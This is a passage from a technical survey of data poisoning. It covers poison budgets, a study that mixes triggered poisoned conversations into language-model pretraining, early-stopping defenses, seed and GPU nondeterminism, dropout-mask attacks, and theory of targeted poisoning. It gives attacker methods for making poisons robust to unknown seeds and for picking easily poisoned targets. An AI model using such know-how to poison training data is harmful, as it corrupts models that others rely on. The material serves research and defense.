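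The three groups' validation accuracies were indistinguishable, leveling off at about 80% after roughly 50 epochs. An attacker with similar data can therefore estimate when the victim's accuracy will stop improving by doing a trial run without poisons. But once the curve is nearly flat, small fluctuations determine which epoch has the highest accuracy, and the attacker can't predict those.

### How training time changes the effect of the budget

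An attacker might want to use a small experiment to predict how much damage a given share of poison will do. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, found that the damage depends on how long the victim trains. They trained language models from scratch, modeled on the openly published OLMo family, with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters and training budgets of 8.7 billion to 39.9 billion tokens.

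They mixed different shares of poisoned text into ordinary web text. The poisons were artificial conversations in which the answer was either random characters or a passage in French. For each poisoned model they trained a clean one with the same architecture, token budget and learning-rate schedule. They then compared the two models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, on clean text at the same point in training. The relative increase $\Delta$ approximately followed a power law in the poison rate $\varepsilon$:

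$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}.$$

The exponent $a$ determines how quickly the damage shrinks as the attacker poisons less data. If an attacker measures the damage at a poisoning rate of 4% but can only poison 1% of the victim's data, the damage will be a quarter as large if $a = 1$ and a sixteenth as large if $a = 2$. In Halder and colleagues' runs, both $a$ and $C$ drifted during training and varied with model size, so an attacker can't assume that an exponent from a short trial run will apply to a longer one. The drift may be partly due to the learning rate, which the schedule lowered during each run.

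Although the poisoned conversations in these runs contained a trigger, the power law describes perplexity on clean text, which measures general damage but doesn't show whether a backdoor works.

Halder and colleagues also offer a theory of why the exponent isn't a whole number. They prove that if training ends exactly at a well-behaved minimum of a smooth loss, the damage normally grows as $\varepsilon^2$. This is because a small share of poison moves the minimum by a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$, and near a minimum the loss grows with the square of the distance. One of their possible explanations for other exponents is that training stops before it reaches the minimum.

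Their argument uses the curvature $\lambda$ of the loss, which differs between directions in the space of weights. Where the loss is steeply curved, the weights settle quickly, and where it is nearly flat they take a long time. Under a constant push of size 1, the weights move by

$$q_T(\lambda) = \frac{1 - e^{-\lambda T}}{\lambda}$$

in training time $T$, which adds up the learning rates of all the steps. With $\lambda = 1$, they have moved almost the full distance of 1 by $T = 10$. With $\lambda = 0.01$, they have moved 9.5 by then, 63 by $T = 100$, and will eventually move 100. A poison can therefore have its largest effects in the flat directions, but those effects take the longest to appear.

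In the theory, the part of the clean task that the model has yet to learn shrinks as $T^{-\beta}$, while the influence of the poison grows as $T^{\gamma}$, with $\beta > \gamma > 0$. For larger models, and leaving out constants, the damage is roughly

$$\Delta \approx \varepsilon\, T^{\gamma-\beta} + \varepsilon^2\, T^{2\gamma}.$$

The first term comes from the poison interacting with the unfinished clean learning, and the second from the poison alone. They are equal when $T = \varepsilon^{-1/(\beta+\gamma)}$, and at that time the damage grows as $\varepsilon^{2\beta/(\beta+\gamma)}$, with an exponent between 1 and 2. In the theory, smaller models behave differently because a mismatch between the training and evaluation data matters more.

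The application to language models is a modeling hypothesis. Halder and colleagues prove the $\varepsilon^2$ result under the stated conditions and derive fractional exponents exactly in a simplified regression model. For language models, they assume that a quadratic approximation describes training near a late checkpoint, that the loss has a particular excess of nearly flat directions, and that the runs end at about the time the two terms balance. A model with 168 million parameters provides some numerical support for the flat directions. They acknowledge that the timing is an assumption, because they can't control or directly measure when the balance occurs.

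That last assumption is hard to reconcile with the experiment. The balancing time depends on $\varepsilon$, but each fitted curve compares different poison rates after about the same amount of training. At a fixed $T$, the formula is a linear term plus a quadratic one, and over a limited range of poison rates such a sum can look like a power law with an exponent between 1 and 2. The evidence that the exponent drifts is therefore stronger than the evidence for the proposed explanation. The drift alone makes the victim's training time important to an attacker trying to predict the damage.

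### Stopping early on purpose

A victim can use stopping before the validation peak as a defense without knowing anything about the attack. Shorter training can also save money, so some victims will train briefly for reasons unrelated to poisoning. Yang and colleagues' 40-epoch runs took 15 minutes each, compared with 78 minutes for 200 epochs.

But stopping early gives only partial protection and lowers accuracy. After two epochs, the poison in Wan and colleagues' test still worked on about one in five texts with the chosen phrase, and validation accuracy was 4.5% lower. They also tried training for all ten epochs at a tenth of the learning rate, which was worse on both counts, with a 29.9% success rate for the poison and an 8.0% loss of accuracy.

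Victims can get more protection than short training gives, for the same loss of accuracy. Yang and colleagues' defense, EPIC, periodically discards training examples whose gradients are unlike those of other examples in their class. With EPIC's mildest setting and 200 epochs of training, the victim's accuracy was 92.50%, almost the same as after 40 epochs without a defense, but the attack succeeded 2.3% of the time instead of 25%. Training with EPIC took much longer (110 minutes), so short training still makes sense for a victim who mainly wants to save compute.

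A victim who is unaware of the attack also has no good criterion for choosing how early to stop because, as Wallace and colleagues point out, they can't measure the attack's success. Wan and colleagues found that attacks on larger models needed fewer training steps to reach the same success rate, so a victim who moves to a larger model but keeps the same number of epochs could lose protection without noticing.

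An attacker who expects an early stop can make larger changes to each image, which worked well within 40 epochs in Yang and colleagues' tests. The attacker could also include more poisons, so that the network sees as many of them in a short run as it otherwise would in a long one. Both approaches make the attack easier to detect. Availability attackers can also choose patterns that networks learn quickly, such as Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' four-patch pattern, though they concede that such patterns are slightly visible.

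Some attackers could also include the stopping time in the calculation. An attack that differentiates through a whole training run, such as Engstrom and colleagues' metagradient method, could aim for success at several plausible stopping times by minimizing

$$\sum_k p_k\, L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_{T_k}),$$

where $p_k$ is the attacker's probability that the victim stops at $T_k$. If the learning-rate schedule doesn't depend on the stopping time, a single simulated run passes through all of these points. Neither Wan and colleagues nor Wallace and colleagues report testing early stopping against poisons made for a victim who stops early. The 21.4% success rate after two epochs therefore comes from an attacker who made no attempt to adapt, and one who did would probably do better.

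## Random initialization, batch order and dropout

Even an attacker who knows the whole recipe, including the step at which training stops, normally doesn't know the random choices $r$. For some targets, the same poisons work with almost any seed, but for others, whether the attack succeeds depends on the seed alone.

### What the seed fixes

| Random choice | When the software makes it | Does the seed fix it? |
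|---|---|---|
| split into training and validation data | before training | yes, if the split is random |
| initial weights | at the start | yes |
| batch order | every epoch | yes |
| augmentation draws | every time it loads an image | yes |
| dropout masks | every step | yes |
| order in which the processor adds numbers | every large sum | no |

Differentially private training adds its noise to this list.

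The order of addition can change a sum because computers round intermediate results. In standard double precision, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. A graphics processor (GPU) divides a long sum among thousands of threads, and the order in which it combines their results can change from run to run. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) lists two more sources of variation in deep learning software: automatic selection of the algorithm for an operation, and atomic operations, in which many threads update the same number in whatever order they arrive.

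These differences are tiny, but training can amplify them. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) reports that 1,000 ten-epoch training runs of a small network produced 1,000 different sets of weights, with none of the differences due to random-number seeds. In *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, Morin and Willetts (2020) fixed every seed and still got varying results on the same GPU with the same software. *Engineering the Neural Automatic Passenger Counter* (2022) reports that when they trained 50 image classifiers with the same and with different seeds, GPU nondeterminism accounted for around 74% of the overall variation in test accuracy. Newer software can make GPU training deterministic, as the passenger-counter project did.

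Different weights don't always produce different predictions, but two models with the same accuracy can differ on the one image a targeted attacker cares about. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that models trained on different types of GPU can have similar accuracy but very different predictions. Deterministic settings don't prevent this, because they only work within one type of GPU.

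None of these experiments involved poisoned data, but they suggest that rounding acts like a second seed that nobody records, especially since Kwok and colleagues sent a network to a different minimum by changing one weight at the start of training. An attacker who found the victim's seed in a public code repository could replay the run only with the same type of GPU and the same software, and only if the victim had switched on deterministic settings. Deterministic operations can be slower, which gives some victims a reason to leave those settings off.

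### Making poisons for an unknown seed

Since the attacker can't know $r$, the natural approach is to make the poisons work on average:

$$\min_{P}\; \mathbb{E}_{r}\Big[L_{\text{adv}}\big(A(D,P;\,h,T,r)\big)\Big].$$

In practice, the attacker replaces the average over all seeds with an average over a limited number of surrogates.

One set of poisons can have a lower average loss than another and still succeed less often. Suppose a negative loss means the attack succeeds. One set gives a loss of −6 with half of all seeds and +2 with the other half, and another gives −1 with every seed. The first set has the lower average, −2, but succeeds with only half of the seeds, while the second succeeds with all of them.

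With too few surrogates, the poisons may overfit to quirks of those particular networks. The attacker can detect this by training new networks on the poisoned data with the same recipe and checking whether the poisons work much worse on them than on the surrogates.

MetaPoison needs about 24 surrogates to reach its full strength, and doesn't work with only one. Giving the surrogates new random weights at every restart may also help. When Huang and colleagues reused the original starting weights instead, the success rate over 100 victim training runs was 51%, compared with 60% for the standard version.

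They call this improvement modest but significant. But if they trained 100 victims for each version, the standard error of the difference is about seven percentage points, so a nine-point gap could easily be chance. A small effect would make sense, because even the version with reused weights had 24 different starting points, and re-initialization raises that number to roughly 80 over 60 rounds of crafting.

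Geiping and colleagues' Witches' Brew attack fooled every victim with poisons made on a single surrogate network when neither side used augmentation. With only one surrogate, MetaPoison adjusts its poisons against a network that is still training and so changes between adjustments. Witches' Brew instead adjusts its poisons against one fully trained network for 250 steps from each of eight random starting points, then keeps the poisons whose gradient matches best. In this test, its attacker could also change each color value by up to 16, twice the limit in the MetaPoison experiments, which may have mattered as much as the method.

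If the victim chooses a validation split at random, the attacker also doesn't know which poisons the victim will train on. Losing some poisons may do little harm beyond reducing their number. Huang and colleagues made 5,000 poisons together and gave victims only 500 of them. These worked better than 500 poisons made as a complete set from the same original images. Huang and colleagues suggest that the larger set may be easier to optimize.

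When the victim fine-tunes a pretrained model, the most important random draws may date from the earlier training. If the victim freezes the pretrained network and trains only a final linear layer to convergence, the fine-tuning seed should hardly matter, but the attacker may still not have the pretrained weights. In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) tested their convex polytope attack without those weights, using 12 surrogates against victims whose pretrained networks had different seeds. When the victims retrained the whole network on 500 images, five of them poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 60% of the time on every architecture that was among the surrogates. It therefore worked reasonably well without the victim's exact pretrained weights, though the attacker had trained the surrogates on the same images as the victim's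 pretrained network.

### How often the seed decides the outcome

Huang and colleagues measured the effect of the seed most directly. They made six sets of 500 poisoned dog images with different crafting seeds, all meant to make one particular bird pass as a dog, and trained 300 victims on each set. The distributions of the adversarial loss were almost identical across the sets, so the attacker's random choices made little difference. But each distribution was centered around zero, the threshold for success, so about half of the victims labeled the bird a dog, although all were trained with the same recipe and equally good poisons.

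To see why the seed mattered so much here, suppose that the final loss follows a bell curve across seeds, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The attack then succeeds with probability

$$\Pr[\text{success}] = \Phi(-\mu/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At $\mu = 0$ the probability is 50%. If stronger poisons lower the mean by one standard deviation, it rises to 84%, and with two it reaches 98%. The seed therefore matters most when the attack is just strong enough to work, and very little when the attack is much stronger or weaker than that.

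The bird was a single target near the threshold. Xu and colleagues provide broader evidence from 900 attacks on images of planes, which had a mean success rate of 78.94%. If the seed were the only source of variation, every attack would have that same underlying success rate, and the results would follow a binomial distribution. The last column below shows that distribution's predictions.

| Victims fooled, out of 8 | Share of the 900 attacks | Share if all attacks had the same rate |
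|---|---|---|
| all 8 | 58.67% | 15% |
| 4 to 7 | 23.89% | 84% |
| 0 to 3 | 17.44% | 1% |

The observed results are much more extreme than the prediction, so most of the variation comes from the choice of target and label. The seed clearly affects the outcome in the middle group, which contains nearly a quarter of the attacks, and in some of the bottom group. Huang and colleagues also found large differences between targets when they used poisoned images of frogs to attack 20 images of planes.

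Xu and colleagues looked for a way to predict these differences without running any attacks. Their measure, ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA), records how consistently clean networks classify the target correctly:

$$\text{EPA} = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{f_{m,n}(x_t) = y_t\}.$$

Here $f_{m,n}$ is the network from the $m$-th random initialization after $n$ epochs, $x_t$ is the target and $y_t$ is its correct label. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when the network predicts $y_t$ and 0 otherwise. For CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues used 100 initializations and 40 epochs, so each target's score averages over 4,000 predictions.

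Targets with a high EPA were harder to poison. Among planes, the attack succeeded 47.28% of the time on the 50 images with the highest EPA and 93.83% on the 50 with the lowest. A network's confidence at the end of training could not replace EPA as a predictor. In one comparison, the attack succeeded on 90.5% of the lower-EPA planes and 46.8% of the higher-EPA planes, even though the final networks were slightly more confident about the lower-EPA ones. Those lower-EPA planes had an average EPA of 0.925, which means they were misclassified at about 3 of the 40 epochs.

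A larger poison budget didn't make up for a difficult target. For ten high-EPA targets, raising the budget from 1% to 5% of the training data increased the attack's success rate only from 63.8% to 72.5%. For ten low-EPA targets, the attack succeeded 70% of the time with a budget of 0.1%.

EPA separates extreme cases better than it ranks ordinary ones. For 200 randomly chosen planes, its correlation with Witches' Brew's success was −0.144, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. It also failed on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. For one pair of classes there, the attack succeeded 65.6% of the time on high-EPA targets and 25% on low-EPA ones, the reverse of the pattern on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, since each class has only 500 training images.

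An attacker with similar data and a good guess at the training recipe can also calculate EPA. An attacker who wants to cause any embarrassing error can pick a target that is easy to poison with almost every seed. One who needs a particular bag to pass a scanner can't choose the target, but might be able to choose among several wrong labels. In Xu and colleagues' tests, success on the same image varied considerably with the label.

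Variation across seeds can also help the victim. Xu and colleagues suggest checking whether the models in an ensemble disagree on vulnerable inputs. If the attack works on half of all seeds and the models fail independently, five models trained on the same poisoned data will all give the same answer only about 6% of the time. A majority vote is less reliable. With three models, it lowers an attack's success rate from 20% to about 10%, but raises a rate of 80% to about 90%.

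### How many victims and targets are enough

An attack that fools eight victims out of eight looks certain to work, but eight trials can't establish that. If the true success rate is $p$, the chance of eight successes is $p^8$. The usual 95% confidence interval includes every rate for which this chance is at least 2.5%:

$$p^8 \ge 0.025 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \ge 0.025^{1/8} \approx 0.63.$$

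An attack that fails against more than a third of victims could therefore have produced this result. Some of the 528 attacks that fooled all eight of Xu and colleagues' victims would probably fail against others, since an attack with a true success rate of 90% has a 43% chance of succeeding eight times out of eight. An experimenter would need 72 successes in a row to support a claim that one attack works at least 95% of the time.

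Extra victims say little about how the attack does on other targets. If an experiment uses $n$ randomly chosen targets, with $m$ victims each, and target $i$ has true success rate $p_i$, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{m}\right).$$

Training more victims per target shrinks only the second term. Geiping and colleagues allow for this by calculating their standard errors across targets. When their attacker ignored augmentation, for example, the success rate was 32.5% with a standard error of 12.27 points. Treating the 80 victims (eight for each of ten targets) as independent would have given only 5.2 points. On these figures, training many more victims for the same ten targets would reduce the standard error only to about 12 points, while doubling the number of targets would reduce it to about 9.

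Even this method fails when every attack succeeds. Geiping and colleagues report a 100% success rate with a standard error of zero, but finding all ten tested targets vulnerable is compatible with 31% of all targets being resistant. In one test, *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* gives convex polytope's success rate as 100.00 ± 7.07, where 7.07 matches the largest standard error possible with 50 trials. A success rate cannot reach 107%, but this range is less misleading than an error of zero. An exact 95% interval for 50 successes in 50 trials runs from 93% to 100%.

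Repeated training runs take a lot of compute on large datasets. Geiping and colleagues trained eight victims per target on CIFAR-10 but only one on ImageNet. They report an 80% success rate on ImageNet with a 0.05% poison budget. If that rate comes from the usual ten targets, the attack succeeded on eight of ten victims, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 44% to 97%.

A sound evaluation should therefore report the number of targets, the number of separately made poison sets, the number of victims per set and the success rate for each target. The victims need different seeds from the surrogates, and the paper should list the random choices that change between victims. A study that varies only the initial weights may miss the effect of batch order. Geiping and colleagues tuned their attack on one group of random cases and evaluated it on another, so the settings were not fitted to the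 test targets.

Attack results also need to be compared with victims trained on clean data, because otherwise some ordinary mistakes would count as successful attacks. In one experiment with 9,000 combinations of target and label, Xu and colleagues found 1,135 in which the clean model already gave the attacker's label, and excluded them. Many of those targets were images that clean networks often got wrong, so the share would be smaller for randomly chosen images.

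Xu and colleagues recommend measuring success on the targets with the highest EPA, arguing that an attack that works only on easy targets doesn't reflect the real threat. This is a good test of an attack's power, but a victim's system may contain easy targets, and the victim needs to know about those too. Reporting results for each target shows both how powerful the attack is and which targets are vulnerable.

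Fixing the random choices can make two attacks easier to compare, but it changes which attacker the results apply to. In *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, error rates varied wildly across repeated runs of a simple label-flipping attack, even with the same initial weights and batch size. For the main comparison, the experimenters therefore trained on all the data at every step, which removed batch order, and gave the attacker's model the same initial weights as the victim's. The resulting success rates apply to an attacker who knows the victim's exact initial weights.

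### Dropout

The dropout rate is part of the recipe, but the masks that determine which units are switched off are drawn at random. When a mask switches off a unit, the poison in that step doesn't affect the weights attached to it. The software compensates by scaling up the outputs of the remaining units, doubling them at a dropout rate of 50%.

Suppose a poison would push one weight by 1 in each epoch without dropout. With a 50% dropout rate, it pushes by 0 or 2 at random. After 40 epochs, the total push averages 40, with a standard deviation of 6.3, or 16%. If 500 poisons push in the same direction and have independent masks, the variation falls to about 0.7%. In a real network, the masks also change how the weights move early in training, so their effect may not average out as fully. But an attacker who knows the dropout rate can draw random masks while making the poisons, just as they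 can draw random augmentations.

Attackers have used dropout mainly as an easy way to vary their surrogates. Zhu and colleagues left it on while making their poisons, so each surrogate became a slightly different network at every step. This gave them a very large number of networks without using more memory. They report that it improved transfer, but their example is loss curves for a single target image.

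The attack in *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) places the target's internal representation at the center of the poisons' representations. Dropout's random masks keep moving that center, which makes the poisons hard to optimize. Averaging each poison's representation over three masks per step, rather than one, raised the success rate by 8.5 percentage points when victims retrained the whole network. The Convex Polytope attack gained nothing from the same averaging, perhaps because it only requires the target's representation to lie somewhere among those of the poisons.

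In both studies, the victims trained without dropout. The results show that simulated masks help an attacker who doesn't know the victim's weights, but not whether poisons become weaker when the victim uses dropout. Testing that would require two groups of victims trained on the same poisons, one with dropout and one without. A third condition, in which the attacker prepares for dropout, would show how much of any weakening occurs because the attacker didn't expect dropout, and how much because dropout makes the network harder to poison in general.

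### Attackers who see or set the random choices

Some attackers have access to the training run, so they don't have to guess the model's weights. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) studies an attacker who sees the current weights at every step and can add new poisons each time. This attacker also knows the update rule and has data similar to the training data, but can't see the clean examples in the current batch. Such access is plausible in collaborative training, where participants repeatedly receive the model and send back contributions.

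An attacker who can see the current weights doesn't need the seed to know the current state of training, because the weights already reflect the initialization and all earlier batches. Only future random choices remain hidden, and the attacker can respond to their effects one step later. In Bouaziz and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, poisoning as little as 1% of the data reduced a model to random guessing. Engstrom and colleagues' poisons, made once before the victim trained, lowered accuracy by 10 to 14 points with a 2.5% budget. The two experiments differ in other ways, so the ability to see the weights may not explain the whole gap.

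Other attackers can set the random choices. Yuan, Oprea and Tan (2023), in *Dropout Attacks*, consider a victim who sends code and data to a cloud service for training. The attacker controls the dropout operation, and so chooses the masks, but can't alter the data, the dropout rate or any other part of training. The attacker could be a dishonest cloud provider, an employee with administrator access, or an outsider who gets a compromised version of the dropout software into the victim's system. Some versions of the attack also need to read the training labels.

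In one of Yuan and colleagues' tests, the attack reduced precision for one class (the share of the model's predictions of that class that were correct) from 81.7% to 47.1% without lowering overall accuracy. In other tests, it left a model little better than random guessing. A cruder way of interfering with the masks did less harm, lowering accuracy only from 82.8% to 79.4%.

The dropout attack has a different threat model from data poisoning, though the damage can look similar. In the notation $A(D,P;\,h,T,r)$, a data poisoner chooses $P$ and has to predict the effect of $r$, whereas the attacker in the dropout study chooses part of $r$ and needs no poisons. Yuan and colleagues place data-ordering attacks, which manipulate the order of the training examples, in the same family. Inspecting the dataset won't reveal either attack, because every example is authentic.

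The victim would need to check the computation instead. This is difficult because any mask could have arisen by chance, and Yuan and colleagues note that recording every mask takes substantial resources. Repeating the run on another machine is not a simple check either, because hardware differences can change the result of a run nobody has tampered with. An attacker with less access might be able to read the random bits in advance but not change them.

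## Whether seeing the learner's random bits helps the attacker in theory

The learner's randomness is public if the attacker can read the random bits before choosing the poisons. Seeing the bits never hurts the attacker, who can ignore them, and it helps a great deal against some learners. But a victim who can choose the learner can pick one where seeing the bits makes no difference.

### The game

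Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, describe the game as follows:

1. The attacker picks a probability distribution over examples labeled 0 or 1.
2. A training sample $S$ of $n$ examples and one target $(x, y)$ come independently from that distribution.
3. The attacker sees the whole sample and the target, including its correct label $y$, and replaces up to a share $q$ of the sample. (The papers write this share as $\eta$.)
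4. The learner trains on the altered sample $S'$.
5. The attacker wins if the trained model gives $x$ the wrong label.

Theorists call this instance-targeted poisoning. The attacker sees every clean example, can replace inputs and labels with anything, and has unlimited computing power. Its only disadvantage is that the target is drawn at random. The learner's error is therefore the share of targets that the model gets wrong when the attacker poisons the training data as effectively as possible against each one.

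A hypothesis is a function that labels every possible input. Theorists judge a learner against a fixed class of hypotheses, such as all straight lines that divide a plane in two. The VC dimension $d$ measures how flexible the class is, as the largest number of points that its hypotheses can label in every possible way. Lines can label the three corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but no set of four points in all sixteen, so $d = 3$ for lines.

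In the realizable setting, some hypothesis in the class makes no mistakes on the distribution. The agnostic setting drops this assumption, so theorists measure excess error, which is the learner's error minus that of the best hypothesis in the class.

Let $A_r(S')$ be the model that the learner produces from data $S'$ with random bits $r$. The learner's error under private and public randomness is

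$$\text{private: } \mathbb{E}_{S,(x,y)}\Big[\max_{S'} \Pr_r\big(A_r(S')(x)\neq y\big)\Big], \qquad \text{public: } \mathbb{E}_{S,(x,y),\,r}\Big[\max_{S'} \mathbf{1}\{A_r(S')(x)\neq y\}\Big],$$

where the maximum runs over all samples within the attacker's budget. Under private randomness, one choice of poisons has to serve for all values of $r$. Under public randomness, the attacker can choose different poisons for each $r$. Suppose one set of poisons works with half of the seeds and another set works with the other half. The attacker wins half the time without seeing the seed, and every time after seeing it.

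### When a perfect hypothesis exists

In *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021) define their default attacker as one who sees the learner's random bits, and call an attacker who doesn't "weak". They work in the realizable setting and first assume that the number of altered examples, $b$, grows more slowly than $n$.

A learner can defend against the weak attacker by training on a random subsample of $\sqrt{n/b}$ examples. With $n = 1{,}000{,}000$ examples and $b = 100$ poisons, the subsample has 100 examples, and the chance that it contains any poison is at most $100 \times 100 / 1{,}000{,}000$, or 1%. An attacker who sees the random bits knows which 100 examples the learner will use and can replace all of them.

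Against that attacker, Gao and colleagues divide the data into $\sqrt{bn}$ blocks, train one hypothesis on each and take a majority vote. In the same example, this gives 10,000 blocks of 100 examples, so 100 poisons can affect at most 1% of the votes. This version uses no random bits. If the attacker can also reorder the data, the learner assigns examples to blocks with a random function, and the guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the function. One drawback is that the majority vote may fall outside the hypothesis class.

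Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues extended the voting method to an attacker who controls a fixed share $q$ of the data in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022). Their learner splits the data into about $7qn$ blocks of about $1/(7q)$ examples each and trains one hypothesis on each block. The attacker can affect roughly a seventh of the blocks, and the proof allows for a sixth. If fewer than a sixth of the hypotheses were wrong about the target before the attack, fewer than a third are wrong afterwards, and the vote is still correct. The chance that a sixth or more were already wrong is at most six times the average error of one block's hypothesis. A suitable training method keeps that average below $7qd$, so the total error is at most $42qd$.

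No learner can do better by more than a constant factor. Hanneke and colleagues construct a distribution in which each of several inputs makes up only about $q/2$ of the data. When one of these is the target, the attacker can often relabel every copy of it in the sample, so the learner can't tell which label is correct. This forces an error of at least $qd/32$ when $qd$ is small, even if the attacker sees no random bits. The voting learner uses no random bits, so the best possible error in the realizable setting is of order $qd$ under both private and public randomness.

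These bounds describe how the error scales but are rarely useful as percentages. A linear classifier on CIFAR-10 images takes 3,072 color values as input and has a VC dimension of 3,073. For this classifier, $42qd$ exceeds 100% even if the attacker alters only one of the 50,000 training images.

Gao and colleagues also prove a result that seems to contradict this one. An attacker who controls any fixed share of the data, however small, can force an error close to 1 for some simple hypothesis classes. In their example, the hypotheses are planes through the origin in three dimensions. The attacker flips the labels in a small region around the target and in the opposite region, which makes the sample look like a clean sample labeled by a different plane.

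However, this result applies only to learners whose error on clean data falls to zero as the sample grows. With enough data, such a learner learns very fine details, including the one the attacker planted. Hanneke and colleagues' learner trains each hypothesis on about $1/(7q)$ examples however large the sample is, so it never becomes precise enough for this attack to work, but its error on clean data also stops improving.

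### The poisoned coin

Random bits become essential in the agnostic setting, even when there is only one possible input. The learner then has just two hypotheses, "always 1" and "always 0", so its task is to guess a coin toss. The attacker picks a coin, which may be biased. The learner sees $n$ tosses and has to guess one more. The attacker knows the result of that extra toss and can change a share $q$ of the $n$ tosses. Without an attacker, a majority vote over enough tosses finds the side that the coin favors, and no method does better than guessing that side.

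Suppose the coin is fair, the learner sees 100 tosses and the attacker can change 10. If the target toss is heads, the attacker turns 10 heads into tails. Tails are then in the majority unless there were at least 60 heads to begin with, which has a probability of 2.8%. The learner therefore guesses wrong about 97% of the time, compared with 50% without the attack.

Collecting more data makes the majority vote easier to attack. The number of heads typically differs from half by about $\sqrt{n}/2$, which is 5 in 100 tosses and 500 in a million. Shifting the count by twice that amount takes 10% of 100 tosses but only 0.1% of a million.

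The learner can't avoid this by moving the cutoff. If it guesses heads only after seeing at least 60 heads in 100 tosses, the attacker can pick a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Hanneke and colleagues show that every deterministic rule has a weak point like this. If the rule guesses heads after seeing only tails, or tails after seeing only heads, the attacker picks a coin that always produces those tosses, and the learner is always wrong. Otherwise, the probability that the rule guesses heads goes continuously from 0 to 1 as the coin's bias changes, so at some bias it is exactly one half.

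The attacker picks that coin. A theorem by Michel Talagrand implies that nearly every sequence of tosses is only a few changes away from one that makes the rule guess the other side. With a million tosses, 3,809 changes (0.38%) are enough to force a wrong guess with probability at least 99.9999%. The main theorem in Hanneke and colleagues' paper is weaker and guarantees only an error of at least about twice that of the best hypothesis. The figure near 100% comes from the proof in their appendix.

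Deterministic learners are still useful when the best hypothesis is nearly perfect. In the agnostic setting, the voting learner's error is at most a constant (at least 2) times the best hypothesis's error, plus a term of order $dq$. When the labels are fair coin flips, the best hypothesis is wrong half the time, so the bound is at least 1, which any learner satisfies.

### A gradual switch from tails to heads

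The majority vote is fragile because one toss can switch its guess from certain tails to certain heads. A randomized learner can make the switch gradually. Let $f$ be the share of heads in the data, and let the learner guess heads with probability

$$g(f) = \frac12 + \frac{f - \frac12}{w},$$

cut off at 0 and 1. The probability rises in a straight line over a range of width $w$ around one half. The attacker can shift $f$ by at most $q$, so the attack raises the chance of a wrong guess by at most $q/w$.

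A wider range gives better protection against the attacker but makes the learner worse at guessing when nobody interferes. Suppose the coin lands heads with probability $\frac12 + s$, and there are so many tosses that $f$ is almost exactly that. Within the range, the learner guesses tails with probability $\frac12 - s/w$, and each such guess is wrong more often than heads would be, by $2s$. The excess error without an attack is therefore $2s(\frac12 - s/w)$. It is largest at $s = w/4$, where it equals $w/8$. Altogether,

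$$\text{excess error} \;\le\; \frac{w}{8} + \frac{q}{w}.$$

The two terms are equal at $w = \sqrt{8q}$, where they sum to $\sqrt{q/2}$. That is about 22 percentage points when the attacker can change 10% of the tosses, 7 points for 1%, and 0.7 points for 0.01%.

In the example of 100 fair tosses with 10 changes, this learner guesses wrong 61% of the time under attack, compared with 97% for the majority vote. But for a coin that lands heads 72% of the time, its excess error is 11 percentage points even without an attacker, while the majority vote would have almost none.

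Chornomaz and colleagues prove that every learner faces this trade-off. If the learner's guesses don't change from mostly tails to mostly heads as the coin's bias moves from $\frac12 - \sqrt{q}$ to $\frac12 + \sqrt{q}$, the learner has an excess error of order $\sqrt{q}$ even without an attack. If they do change, that range contains about $1/\sqrt{q}$ steps of length $2q$, so on at least one step the probability of guessing heads rises by an amount of order $\sqrt{q}$. The attacker picks a coin in the middle of that step and makes the data look as if they came from whichever end makes the wrong guess more likely. So no learner can reduce the excess error below order $\sqrt{q}$, even if its random bits are secret.

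A class with VC dimension $d$ behaves like $d$ separate coins, each of which accounts for about $1/d$ of the tosses. An attacker who corrupts only the target's coin can control a share $dq$ of its tosses, which suggests an excess error of order $\sqrt{dq}$. The argument fails if the tosses of one coin give the learner information about another, so the proof draws each coin's bias independently at random. Chornomaz and colleagues also found a learner that achieves this rate up to a logarithmic factor. It draws a hypothesis $h$ at random with probability proportional to $e^{-t \cdot (\text{training error of } h)}$, a method borrowed from differential privacy. Changing a share $q$ of the data moves each training error by at most $q$, so each hypothesis's probability changes by at most a factor of $e^{2tq}$. The constant $t$ plays the same role as the width of the range in the coin problem. A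 larger $t$ favors hypotheses with low training error more strongly but makes the learner easier to manipulate.

Again, the result is about rates. The proven upper limit, $36\sqrt{dq}\,\log(e/dq)$, is below 100% only when $dq$ is less than about four in a million.

Randomness helps the learner much less when the attacker has no particular target. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, studied several older models in which the attacker tries to raise the overall error. In one, malicious noise, randomized hypotheses halve the best achievable error, which is $q/(1-q)$ without randomness. With 10% of the data corrupted ($q = 0.1$), it falls from 11.1% to 5.6%.

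### One random number for every dataset

Chornomaz and colleagues show how to turn any learner that relies on private randomness into a second learner that does equally well against an attacker who sees the second learner's random bits. A learner whose random bits are public therefore doesn't have to have the weak point that every deterministic learner has in the coin problem.

Let $p_S(x)$ be the probability that the first learner labels $x$ as 1 after training on $S$. The second learner draws a single number $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1, and uses it as the threshold for every dataset and every input:

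$$\text{label } x \text{ as } 1 \text{ if } u \le p_S(x), \text{ and as } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

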